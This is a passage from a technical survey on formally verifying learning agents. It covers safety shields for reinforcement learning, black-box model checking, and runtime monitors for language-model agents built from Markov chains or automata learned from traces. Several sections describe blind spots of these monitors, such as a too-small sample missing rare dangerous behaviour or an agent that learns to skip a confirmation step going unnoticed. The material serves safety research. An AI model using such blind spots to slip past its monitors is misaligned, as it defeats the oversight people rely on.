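Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether or not the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The energy used to keep the water warm depends on the water level in a way nobody knows in advance, so the agent has to learn which levels need the least energy.

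The computation treats this as a game between two players. The agent opens or closes the valve, and the environment chooses the flows. A state is safe if the agent can avoid a violation for ever, whatever the environment does. The review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that finds these states by working backwards from the violations:

1. Mark every state that breaks the property as dangerous.
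2. Add every state in which, for each action the agent could take, the environment has a move that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.

The states that remain form the winning region, W. In state s, the shield allows the actions

A(s) = {a : next(s, a, e) ∈ W for every environment move e}.

The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the game graph.

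The table covers the bottom of the tank, in whole litres and one-second steps. The valve is closed, so the level falls by 0 or 1 litre per step. Each column gives the number of seconds the valve must still stay closed.

| Level | 0 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Dangerous (round 2) |
| 1 | Safe | Dangerous (round 1) | Dangerous (round 1) |
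| 0 | Violation | Violation | Violation |

In round 1, the algorithm adds the states at level 1 in which the valve has to stay closed, because the tank could be empty a second later. In round 2, it adds the state at level 2 with two seconds left before the valve can open, because the next state could be level 1 with one second left. Level 1 is safe if the agent can open the valve immediately, since at least as much water then flows in as out.

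If the agent closes the valve at level 3, the tank could be at level 2 a second later, with two seconds left before the agent may reopen the valve. The shield therefore blocks closing at level 3. It allows closing at level 4, which leads to level 3 at worst. Opening the valve can add six litres before the agent may close it again. From level 93 this gives at most 99 litres, but from 94 the tank could overflow, so the shield blocks opening above 93. Alshiekh and colleagues report these limits for the full game, which has 602 states.

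A monitor that reacted only when the tank was almost full could be too late, because the valve might have to stay open for two more seconds. The shield acts earlier because the consequences of each action have already been computed.

### Before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. With the valve open at level 3, the only action on the list would be to keep it open. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. If the agent tried to close the valve at level 3, this shield would keep it open.

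According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, preemptive shields are easy to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and harder to add to others. A post-posed shield is generally easy to add. It works even with a policy that has stopped learning, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a post-posed shield replaces an action that the agent proposed, the agent needs a rule for assigning the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the reward to the action that was carried out. For the proposed action, they consider recording either a penalty or the same reward. The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions. The shield then selects the highest-ranked safe one, and the agent can update its estimates for several actions after a single step.

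With either kind of shield, the agent never breaks the property as long as the environment stays within the model. This holds from the agent's first random action, however slowly it learns. Policy updates don't need re-verification, because every policy acts through the same shield. The shield only removes behaviour, like a safe learning operator that deletes transitions, and it is computed so that the agent always has at least one action left.

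Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks no more than necessary. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, a violation would then be possible whatever the agent did next.

A learner can also still find a good policy when a shield restricts its actions. Together, the shield and the environment form a new Markov decision process, and any algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in such a process will find the best one the shield permits. This argument requires the shield's rule for replacing actions to stay fixed. In general, the learner must also see the shield's internal state, such as how much longer the valve must stay open.

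### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four small problems, and every shield with a reported computation time took two seconds or less to compute. In one test, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. With a shield, the car learned faster and never crashed, while without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, where the agent controlled a submarine, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine could surface and left the agent's performance unchanged.

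In the water tank, agents with and without shields both found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner. In a grid world with bombs, a robot without a shield broke the safety rules during training despite large penalties for unsafe actions. It also did not reach the highest reward, although a shielded robot did.

These results show that a shield can prevent violations while an agent learns and can save the agent time. They provide little evidence about shields with inaccurate models, because the grid-world models were exact.

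### Shields that allow some risk

A shield of this kind treats a one-in-a-million accident the same as a near-certain one. If every action carries some risk, no state counts as safe and the designers can't build the shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses a Markov decision process as the model and calculates how risky each action is.

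Let v(s, a) be the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state after the agent takes action a in state s. This is the risk if the agent makes the safest choices from then on. A probabilistic model checker computes it for every action, and the shield allows a if

δ · v(s, a) ≤ minimum of v(s, b) over all actions b.

The threshold δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5 it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, so if the safest action carries a 2% risk, the shield allows risks of up to 4%. The safest action always remains available, so the agent can't get stuck. But if some action carries no risk, the shield blocks every action that carries any risk, unless δ is 0.

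*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead uses a fixed limit, allowing an action if its risk over the next h steps is at most ε. The horizon is finite because even a rare accident can become almost certain over unlimited time.

### PAC-MAN and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on PAC-MAN, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They first observed each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each turn given the player's approximate position. They used these counts to set the probabilities in the model.

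The full game has about 10⁵⁰ states in one of the mazes, mainly because each dot may or may not still be there. The dots affect the score but not the danger, so the team left them out, which reduced the model to about 10¹² states. This was still too many to check at once, so the team looked only ten steps ahead and treated each position and each ghost separately, which left individual models of about a million states.

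The table gives average results over 300 training games. A player earns 10 points per dot, loses 1 point per step, and gains or loses 500 points at the end.

| Maze size and ghosts | Time to compute the shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7, one ghost | 584 s | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | 1,072 s | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
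| 17 × 10, three ghosts | 3,681 s | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | 19,941 s | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but the player still lost most games against three ghosts and never won against four. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being surrounded. The risk can therefore be low over the next few steps but high over a whole game. Looking further ahead would help, but the largest shield already needed 269,426 runs of the model checker, which took about five and a half hours on one processor core.

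In the other test, a fork-lift truck collected packages in a warehouse while avoiding other trucks. The shield was active only at the crossings nearest the exit, where most of the traffic was. Without it, the average score was −186 and the truck completed 16% of its runs. Shielding two crossings raised these figures to −27.6 and 31%, and shielding eight raised them to 420 and 71%. Covering more positions made little further difference, so a designer may be able to save work by shielding only the most dangerous places.

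### Small risks that add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. Suppose a drone reaches ten points where it can take a shortcut, each with a 3% risk of crashing, and a safe route is always available afterwards. A shield with ε = 0.05 allows every shortcut. If the drone takes all ten, its total risk of crashing is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They considered judging each action by assuming that the agent would make the worst choices afterwards. This would set a real limit on the total risk, but it could block too many actions, or even all of them.

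*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and allow every policy that respects it. For example, a robot might enter one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and a dangerous one that leads to disaster, and the total risk must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the dangerous action only in the left room is within the limit, and so is one that takes it only in the right room. But a shield that allowed both policies would also allow the robot to take the dangerous action in both rooms, which makes disaster certain.

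A shield with a guaranteed limit therefore has to allow some acceptable policies and block others. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any further policy would break its guarantee. They build shields step by step from records of an agent's past actions and its proposed next action. The shield can start restrictive and allow more as the agent runs, while keeping the total risk within the limit throughout.

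In experiments, these shields were much less restrictive than other shields with the same guarantee. Their main weakness is that they may need many recorded situations before they allow much. Unlike a fixed list of safe actions, they also depend on the agent's history, because a risk that is acceptable at first may not be after the agent has taken other risks.

### Assured reinforcement learning

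Designers can also start from requirements for the whole task and use them to choose a rough policy before learning begins. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, do this in three stages:

1. Build an abstract Markov decision process that combines many detailed states into one. For example, a whole room becomes a single state.
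2. Generate policies for this small model, and use a probabilistic model checker to find those that meet every requirement. Among these, keep the ones that offer the best trade-offs between the designers' goals.
3. Choose one of the remaining policies, remove the detailed actions that conflict with it, and let the agent learn within these limits.

In the first case study, an agent collects flags in a building and tries to reach an exit without being caught by security cameras. It must reach the exit with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average. The abstract model has 448 states, compared with 14,976 in the detailed one, but still allows about 4 × 10⁹⁹ policies. Mason and colleagues generated 10,000 of these policies at random, checked them with PRISM, and found only 14 that met both requirements.

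They then trained agents under three of these 14 policies, and one agent without limits. Agents earned one point per flag and one for reaching the exit. An agent that was caught lost its flags and another point.

| Abstract policy | Probability of reaching the exit | Expected reward | Training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 4.01 | 20 million |
| A | 0.90 | 2.85 | 100,000 |
| B | 0.81 | 3.62 | 100,000 |
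| C | 0.78 | 4.50 | 100,000 |

The results for the three limited agents matched what the model checker had computed for their abstract policies. The unlimited agent did not reach the required probability. It also earned less than the agent with policy C, although it trained for 200 times as long. Mason and colleagues found no improvement even after more than a billion episodes.

The second case study simulates a system that helps a person with dementia wash their hands. The system can give spoken prompts or call a caregiver. The designers wanted regular visits from the caregiver without too many calls, so they required the probability of a call during each wash to be between 0.05 and 0.2. They also wanted to keep distress from repeated prompts low.

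Of 10,000 random abstract policies, 786 met the requirement. A system trained without limits called the caregiver in 0.04% of washes and had a distress score of 8.31. Systems trained under three of the verified policies called the caregiver in 8%, 13% and 18% of washes, with distress scores of 2.17, 1.70 and 1.38. For the last policy, the model checker had computed 17% rather than 18%, and Mason and colleagues attribute this small difference to incomplete learning.

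Assured reinforcement learning gives a weaker guarantee during learning than a shield does. The abstract model of the flag task assumes that the agent already knows the least visible route past each camera. The camera at the doorway to room A detects an agent with probability 0.06 on that route and 0.18 in full view. The room has only one doorway, so the agent must pass the camera twice. The probability that it passes undetected both times is 0.94² ≈ 0.88 on the least visible route and 0.82² ≈ 0.67 in full view, which is already below the required 0.75.

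Mason and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee assumes the agent has trained enough to find an optimal policy. An agent that is still learning can therefore break the requirement while following a verified abstract policy. This is a serious limitation for agents that learn in the field, where early mistakes matter.

### If the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee depends on its model being accurate. If a fault in the water supply let in 3 litres per second instead of 2, opening the valve at level 93 could bring the tank to 102 litres, and the shield would allow it. Sensors can fail too. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

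Alshiekh and colleagues reply that some model is unavoidable. If an action is dangerous only in certain states, blocking it at the right time requires information about those states. Their model also needs much less detail than one that predicts the environment exactly, because it has to cover only what could happen, not how often.

Designers can allow for errors in the model by making it cover a wider range of behaviour. If they assumed an inflow of up to 3 litres per second, the shield would block opening the valve above level 90 instead of 93. This restricts the learner only slightly in a large tank, but where safety margins are narrower, a broader model could leave no safe action.

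Probabilistic shields are more exposed to this problem, because a wrong probability can change which actions they allow. The counts behind the PAC-MAN model would become misleading if the ghosts started to behave differently. Mason and colleagues left for future work a way to update their abstract model when the agent's experience contradicts it. After an update, they would have to verify the requirements again and might need a new abstract policy.

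Much of the recent work on shields concerns this problem. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists reliable models and guarantees in a changing world among the main open challenges. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are about shields that adapt. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are about robust shields. "Robust" usually means that the guarantee holds for a range of possible models, which could come from confidence intervals like those for the retry system.

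### If the shield blocks useful exploration

An agent learns by trying actions, so a shield that blocks too many can keep it from finding the best policy or slow its search. In an example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a package between buildings, and in each grid cell the wind has a 5% chance of pushing it off course. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly around the buildings and earned a lower reward. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more than with no shield or with ε = 0.

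Limits can slow learning considerably, as they did in the hand-washing study. The system had to learn which style of voice worked best, but the abstract policies often prevented it from giving a prompt. The limited systems trained for 100 million episodes, compared with one million for the system without limits. At five washes a day, even one million episodes would take more than 500 years, so either version would have to do most of its learning in simulation.

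Jansen and colleagues propose loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress and tightening it again when progress resumes. The shield already stores the risk of each action, so changing the threshold δ requires no new model checking. But if the shield keeps changing, the proof that learning will converge no longer applies.

Researchers disagree about whether learning is still guaranteed to converge under a fixed shield. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that algorithms which converge without a shield also converge with one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) argues that shields which reject actions give no such guarantee in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent the policy. The two claims are compatible if the deep learning algorithm had no convergence guarantee without the shield. The 2023 paper's shields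 combine the policy with noisy sensor readings to produce a safer policy, instead of marking each action as safe or unsafe.

The shield's design also affects how well the agent learns. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a robot that had to avoid a moving opponent in a 15 × 9 grid world. The robot learned the best path only when it could rank three actions per step, instead of choosing just one, and received no penalty for actions the shield rejected. Otherwise, it learned a worse path.

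### If the agent comes to depend on the shield

An agent may never learn to avoid an action that its shield always corrects. If the water-tank agent tries to close the valve at level 3 and receives the reward for keeping it open, it can learn to treat closing as a good choice there. Without the shield, the same policy could empty the tank.

Penalising rejected actions teaches the agent to avoid some of them, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still include unsafe actions. They conclude that a post-posed shield has to stay active after training whether or not the agent receives penalties. It also makes sense to keep a preemptive shield active, since the agent has never had to evaluate the actions the shield left off its list.

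This is less of a drawback for a system that learns online, because the shield has to stay active anyway while the policy can change. But the shield then becomes a permanent part of the system, and if it fails, the system could behave in ways that nobody has tested. Designers also need a fallback, such as braking or landing, in case the system enters a state from which the shield can no longer guarantee safety.

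Designers who want to remove the shield would first have to check the finished policy by itself.

### Larger and less certain environments

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. The number of states is only a rough guide to difficulty. Jansen and colleagues computed shields for a PAC-MAN model with 10¹² states, which was possible because they looked only ten steps ahead and could divide the work into small parts. An environment of the same size might be too difficult if events much further ahead mattered or if its parts could not be separated.

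The basic methods also assume that the shield has access to the exact state. For some non-trivial examples, researchers have built shields that need to observe only part of it. These shields allow only safe actions, but they also block some safe ones. Researchers have also extended shields to continuous movement and to teams of agents, though most verification problems become undecidable when each agent has to decide separately. Most early applications were computer games, and shields were only recently applied to robotics and autonomous driving.

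Response properties are difficult for another reason. A shield can keep a drone from draining its battery before it reaches its destination, since it could then never arrive. But the shield can't easily detect when a drone that could still arrive has delayed too long.

The altered rover plan that broke P2 has the same difficulty, because L could leave the cycle between CRT and DDP by transmitting on any visit to CRT. A shield that blocked only dead ends would allow the cycle. If L's learning algorithm tried every allowed action from time to time, L would eventually transmit in CRT and then receive. Otherwise the shield would have to force L to transmit at some point, but P2 sets no deadline for this.

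## What can be checked when nobody has written a model?

A shield, like the other methods described so far, starts from a model whose structure people supplied. Often no such model exists. A company may buy software without seeing its design, or rely on old code that is too large to summarise. An agent built on a language model has no table of states and transitions that anyone could read. In these cases, a program can try to learn a model from the system's behaviour and then check that model.

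### Learning a model through experiments

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999), in *Black Box Checking*, combined learning, testing and model checking for systems whose inner structure is unknown. One use they had in mind was a customer who must test a system before accepting it but has no access to the design. Their method needs four assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, so the same input in the same state always has the same effect.
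- The tester can reset the system to its single initial state.
- The tester knows all the possible inputs and can see whether the system accepts each one.
- The system has at most n states, for some known n.

The method then works in a loop:

1. Learn a first model from short experiments.
2. Model check it.
3. If the checker finds a counterexample, reset the real system and try the same steps on it. If the system carries them out, report an error. If it refuses one, use the refusal to correct the model and return to step 2.
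4. If the checker finds no counterexample, run a conformance test, which looks for differences between the model and the system. If it finds one, correct the model and return to step 2. If it finds none, the system satisfies the property.

The learning steps use an algorithm by Dana Angluin, which keeps its results in a table. Each row stands for an input sequence that leads from the initial state to some state. Each column stands for a sequence to try from there, and each cell records whether the system accepted the row's sequence followed by the column's. The algorithm treats rows with identical entries as the same state until an experiment shows that they differ.

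Suppose a tester can operate lander L but cannot read its plan. Each input is a pair of actions, first I's and then L's, so rt means that I receives while L transmits. The property to check is that rt never happens twice in a row. In the state TRANSMITTING, L accepts rt, rp, dt and dp and refuses rr and dr. No test has yet shown that any of these inputs changes L's state, so the first model has a single state in which L can always transmit or pause. The model checker returns rt, rt as a counterexample.

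If L has the edit that broke P1, it stays in TRANSMITTING and carries out both steps, so the tester has found a real error using a one-state model. If L has its original plan, it refuses the second rt because it is now in RECEIVING, and the algorithm adds a second state.

The two-state model satisfies the property but is wrong. L refuses rt in both RECEIVING and PAUSING, so the model treats them as one state. A conformance test that assumes L has only two states can miss this error. A test that allows for three states also tries rp followed by rr. The model accepts this sequence but L refuses it, so the algorithm separates the two states and learns the correct model of L.

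When the counterexample is a loop, as it would be for P2, the tester cannot follow it forever, so it runs the loop for n + 1 rounds, where n is the most states the system can have. If the system completes them all, at least two rounds must have begun in the same state, so the system can repeat the loop forever. The rovers' product has at most 12 states, so 13 rounds would be enough.

### The price of a missing state

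The conformance test, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently, has to consider that the real system may have more states than the model. If the model has l states, the test goes to each of them and tries every continuation of up to n − l + 1 inputs. With p possible inputs, the number of continuations of the greatest length is

p^(n − l + 1).

For a three-state model of L with six inputs, this gives 6 continuations per state if n is 3, 216 if n is 5, and about 1.7 million if n is 10. Each additional possible state multiplies the number of continuations by six.

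No method can avoid exponential growth in every case. Peled and colleagues prove this with an n-state automaton that works like a combination lock. One exact sequence of n − 1 inputs leads to the fault, and any wrong input sends the system back to the start. A tester who has skipped even one sequence cannot rule out that it leads to the fault. With 10 states and six inputs, there are about 10 million sequences to try.

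Finding an error can therefore take much less time than establishing that there is none. If the system has an error, the running time of Peled and colleagues' method grows exponentially only with l, the system's actual number of states. If it has no error, the conformance test adds a term that grows exponentially with n − l. They call combination locks pathological and show that for almost all randomly generated machines, the method finds an existing error in polynomial time, although establishing that such a machine has no error still takes a long time.

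If nobody knows n, the tester can run the method for as long as time allows. Any violation of a safety property that the tester finds is real. If the tester finds none, the system is either correct or larger than some size that depends on how long the test ran.

Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues report in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* that many users of black-box checking lose much of its advantage by model checking only the final model. When the full model could be learned, checking every intermediate model as well found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when only the final model was checked. When the full model could not be learned, the method still found 94% of the safety violations in a demanding set of industrial benchmarks. This is strong evidence that black-box checking finds faults quickly, but a learning agent's harmless changes also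 need to be approved.

### Starting from an outdated model

After a system changes, its old model may still be mostly right. The method that Groce, Peled and Yannakakis proposed in *Adaptive Model Checking* in 2002, and described at greater length in 2006, uses the old model to speed up learning. It first model checks the old model and tries any counterexample on the changed system. If the system refuses it, Angluin's algorithm starts, with up to three kinds of information already in its table:

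- the steps of the refuted counterexample
- the old access sequences, which led to each state of the old model
- the old separating sequences, which told its states apart.

Every experiment still runs on the changed system, so outdated sequences can waste time but cannot put false entries in the table. Groce and colleagues also prove that if the old model is correct, either the access sequences or the separating sequences are enough to recover it without a conformance test.

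The experiments tested the method on two models of a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several memories. For each model, they used two properties that the system violates and altered the model so that it no longer matched the system. The table gives the time in seconds to find each violation. All three adaptive versions also used the refuted counterexample.

| System | Property | From scratch | Old access sequences | Old separating sequences | Both |
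|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 529 states | 1 | 1,234 | 423 | 682 | 195 |
| 529 states | 2 | 934 | 424 | 674 | 198 |
| 136 states | 1 | 913 | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| 136 states | 2 | 13,917 | 14 | 14 | 7 |

Groce and colleagues summarise the speed advantage as a factor of 2.2 to 100, but the times in the table give factors from 1.4 to almost 2,000. Using both kinds of old sequence was always best.

The one advantage of learning from scratch was that it found shorter counterexamples. In the larger system, these were 90 and 113 steps long, found with models of 258 and 174 states. The adaptive versions first rebuilt at least 486 states and then returned counterexamples of 211 and 539 steps, which would be harder for an engineer to follow. Groce and colleagues therefore recommend starting from scratch when a short counterexample is likely, and reusing the old model when the change is small.

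The kind of change matters as well. If the system has lost a transition, the algorithm detects this quickly because the system refuses the input. If a transition now leads to a different existing state, the old separating sequences can usually identify the new target. New states are harder because the old sequences may not distinguish them from each other or from old states, and then the algorithm needs the slow conformance test to find the difference. In the worst example Groce and colleagues give, the system works exactly as before but now requires a security code at the start. The code works like a combination lock and makes every old access sequence useless.

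The experiments leave out the hardest cases for a system that learns while it runs. The alterations did not change the number of states, and every property checked was false, so the timings do not show how long it takes to verify a correct system after a change.

An agent in the field also cannot reset the world, so someone would have to run the experiments on a copy of the agent in a simulator. The copy must stop learning during the test, or the early answers may describe a different system from the later ones. *Grey-Box Checking* (2006) reduces how much of the model must be learned when engineers already know some of the components.

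### Learning from the runs of language-model agents

Language-model agents do not fit the assumptions of black box checking, because an agent may act differently when given the same instruction twice and can receive any text as input. Researchers instead record many of an agent's runs, known as traces, and estimate a Markov chain from them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use such a chain to predict danger while an agent is working. An earlier version of the paper had the title *Pro2Guard* (2025). Their main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in five steps:

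1. Experts choose yes-or-no statements that matter for safety, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "ten minutes have passed". A state of the model is one combination of answers.
2. The agent performs its task many times, and a program translates each trace into a sequence of these states.
3. The program counts how often each state follows each other state and turns the counts into probabilities.
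4. PRISM computes, for each state, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state from there.
5. While the agent works, the monitor looks up this probability for the current state and intervenes if it is below a threshold θ.

Three statements give at most eight states, however complicated the house or the language model is. In the example chain, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and 31 of those times it turned the stove on next, so this transition gets a probability of about 17%.

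A transition that never occurred in the traces may still be possible. ProbGuard therefore adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. If a state has three possible successors and the agent left it 20 times, a successor it never moved to gets a probability of 1/23, or about 4%, instead of zero.

### Prevented violations and false alarms

The household tests used an agent built on GPT-4o-mini and 30 traces for each task. ProbGuard could either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider. The table gives average results.

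| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented 94% of the unsafe runs. It also cut completed tasks by more than four fifths, so the agent was safe largely because it did very little. Warning the agent instead prevented 65% of the unsafe runs and kept 80% of the completed tasks. This is a much better trade-off, but it depends on the agent following the warning, and one run in seven was still unsafe.

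Wang and colleagues report false-alarm rates only for a second application, the driving system Apollo, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor warned before every violation in seven scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe scenarios, but in three scenarios it warned less than a second before the violation. With θ = 0.5, it raised false alarms in 75% of the safe scenarios. With θ = 0.7, it warned as much as 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. The longest warnings are therefore of little practical use, since a monitor that always raises an alarm would give even earlier ones.

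Running PRISM took 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. Because the chain stays fixed, ProbGuard can compute the probabilities once and store them. This reduced the overhead to between 5 and 8 milliseconds for the smallest models and less than 50 milliseconds for models with 32 states. In the driving tests, the overhead was about 100 milliseconds.

### What a sample of traces can guarantee

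ProbGuard can offer a statistical guarantee if it has enough traces. Wang and colleagues aim for a computed probability within 0.1 of the true one, with 95% confidence. This takes between 530 and about 100,000 traces per task for the household agent, and a weaker form of the guarantee takes between 185 and 1,016 for the driving system. The experiments used 30 traces, so the results in the table are evidence that the monitor can help, but they don't come with this guarantee.

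A small sample can easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent does something dangerous in 2% of its runs, there is a 55% chance that 30 traces contain no example of it.

Even an unlimited number of traces would not correct a poor choice of states. The statements about the stove and the kitchen have the same answers whether or not the user has just asked the robot to fetch a parcel, but the robot is more likely to leave if it has been asked. The chain uses only the current state, so it averages the two situations, underestimating the risk in one and overestimating it in the other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover this kind of error.

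In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) try to recover such hidden differences from the traces. A language model first sorts the agent's actions and observations into categories. The learning algorithm Alergia then arranges the traces in a tree and merges points that are followed by statistically similar behaviour. Two moments with the same label can remain separate states if different behaviour tends to follow them. This needs less work from experts, but if the language model sorted an action wrongly, the mistake would carry over into the chain. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use their chains to explain agents' strategies and to pass those strategies on to smaller language models, so their results do not show how well such chains predict violations.

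*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether a chain fits by comparing how long the chain takes to reach success with how long the agent took in its traces. The test found no significant difference for any of seven agent frameworks. This result is reassuring about the time to success, but a chain can match that time and still be wrong about a particular danger along the way.

### Noticing that the agent has changed

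If the robot learns to leave the kitchen more often, the old chain will underestimate the risk. The chain describes the robot and its environment together, so the estimate can also become too low when only the environment changes, for example because users start to interrupt the robot more. ProbGuard collects its traces before release and does not update the chain afterwards, so it cannot detect either change. Wang and colleagues leave updates during operation to future work.

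*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) takes the other approach. It observes an agent's inputs and outputs and translates them into events in a formal model. As Koohestani describes it, the program keeps updating a Markov decision process while the agent runs, and a probabilistic model checker evaluates the current version. The model can therefore follow an agent that learns, but with a delay, because new observations have to outweigh older ones. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues point out that people still have to define the abstraction by hand. If the agent learns a kind of action that the abstraction leaves out, more data will not add it to the model.

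A simpler automaton can show when an agent is doing something new. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives each kind of action its own state and, apart from some one-off cases, draws a transition wherever one action followed another in the traces. A coding agent that searches, edits and searches again produces a loop between two states. The automata for twelve datasets had between 7 and 43 states. They could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs from the same dataset on average, but at most 51% in runs from a different one. A step without a matching transition is therefore a useful sign that the old model no longer applies.

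Some changes leave no such sign. When Cho and colleagues deleted a single action from a run, the automata rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset, so an agent that learned to skip a confirmation step could sometimes go unnoticed. If an agent changed only how often it takes familiar steps, its behavior would still match the automaton perfectly.

Frequencies contain more information about failure than whether the automaton can follow a run. Cho and colleagues measured how well different scores ranked failing runs above successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The share of steps that the automaton could follow scored about 0.5. A classifier that also used how often each state occurred and how unusual the transitions were scored up to 0.94 on complete runs.

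Detecting failure early was harder. On a coding benchmark where 84% of runs fail, a monitor that judged each run about a third of the way through caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about five in six of the successful runs. Flagging every run scored slightly better on the combined measure of accuracy that Cho and colleagues use.

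Replacing the language model may matter less than changing the agent's tools. In three sets of customer-service tasks, one automaton built from the traces of four language models covered every step each model took. But when classifiers trained on one model's runs were tested on another's, their average score fell from 0.88 to 0.79. After the language model is replaced, the old transitions may still be right, but their probabilities need to be re-estimated.

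Cho and colleagues built each new automaton in at most 110 milliseconds, but collecting enough runs to justify it takes far longer. By their formula, it takes about 693 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing every transition in an automaton with 51 transitions, if each appears in at least 1% of runs. If the agent changes again before it has completed that many runs, the new automaton will mix old behaviour with new.

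## Can a learned neural network policy be model checked?

A model checker can verify a neural network policy if the environment has a finite model small enough to search. The network receives the current state as a list of numbers and computes a score for each action, and the agent chooses the action with the highest score. The weights alone are not enough to determine which states the agent will reach, so a program has to combine the network with a Markov decision process of its environment.

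### Querying the network in each reachable state

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that builds the Markov chain for a trained policy directly from the network:

1. Start in the initial state and ask the network for its action there.
2. Look up the states that this action can lead to, and add them to the chain with their probabilities.
3. Repeat this for every new state until no more appear.
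4. Pass the chain to Storm, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability of the property.

Suppose a robot crosses an icy floor of six cells. Cells 1, 2 and 3 form the top row, and cells 4, 5 and 6 the bottom row. The robot starts in cell 1, its goal is cell 6, and cell 3 is a hole. At each step, it moves in the direction it chose, slips to the left of that direction, or slips to the right, each with probability one third. If it hits a wall, it stays where it is.

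The table shows the actions that a trained network might choose and the chain that results.

| Cell | Network's action | Next cells, each with probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down | 4, 2 or 1 |
| 2 | Down | 5, 1 or 3 (hole) |
| 4 | Right | 5, 1 or 4 |
| 5 | Right | 6 (goal), 2 or 5 |

Let hᵢ be the probability that the robot eventually falls into the hole from cell i. Each value is the average of the values of the next cells, with 1 for the hole and 0 for the goal:

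h₁ = (h₄ + h₂ + h₁) / 3
h₂ = (h₅ + h₁ + 1) / 3
h₄ = (h₅ + h₁ + h₄) / 3
h₅ = (0 + h₂ + h₅) / 3

The solution is h₁ = 1/2, so the robot has a 50% chance of falling in. If the network chose left in cell 2 instead, the robot could only move to cell 1, slip down to cell 5 or bump into the wall above. The chain would then never include cell 3, and the risk would be zero.

The tool uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any architecture, and it checks the network itself rather than an approximation. However, it requires a finite number of states and actions and a policy that depends only on the current state.

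### Sizes, times and faults

Gross and colleagues tested the tool on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. Frozen Lake is a version of the icy floor on a 4 × 4 grid with four holes. In the taxi task, the agent must carry passengers without running out of fuel. In the collision task, it must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Environment | States in the full model | States under the policy | Time to build the chain | Time to check it | Result |
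|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 s | Negligible | Falls in with probability 0.18 |
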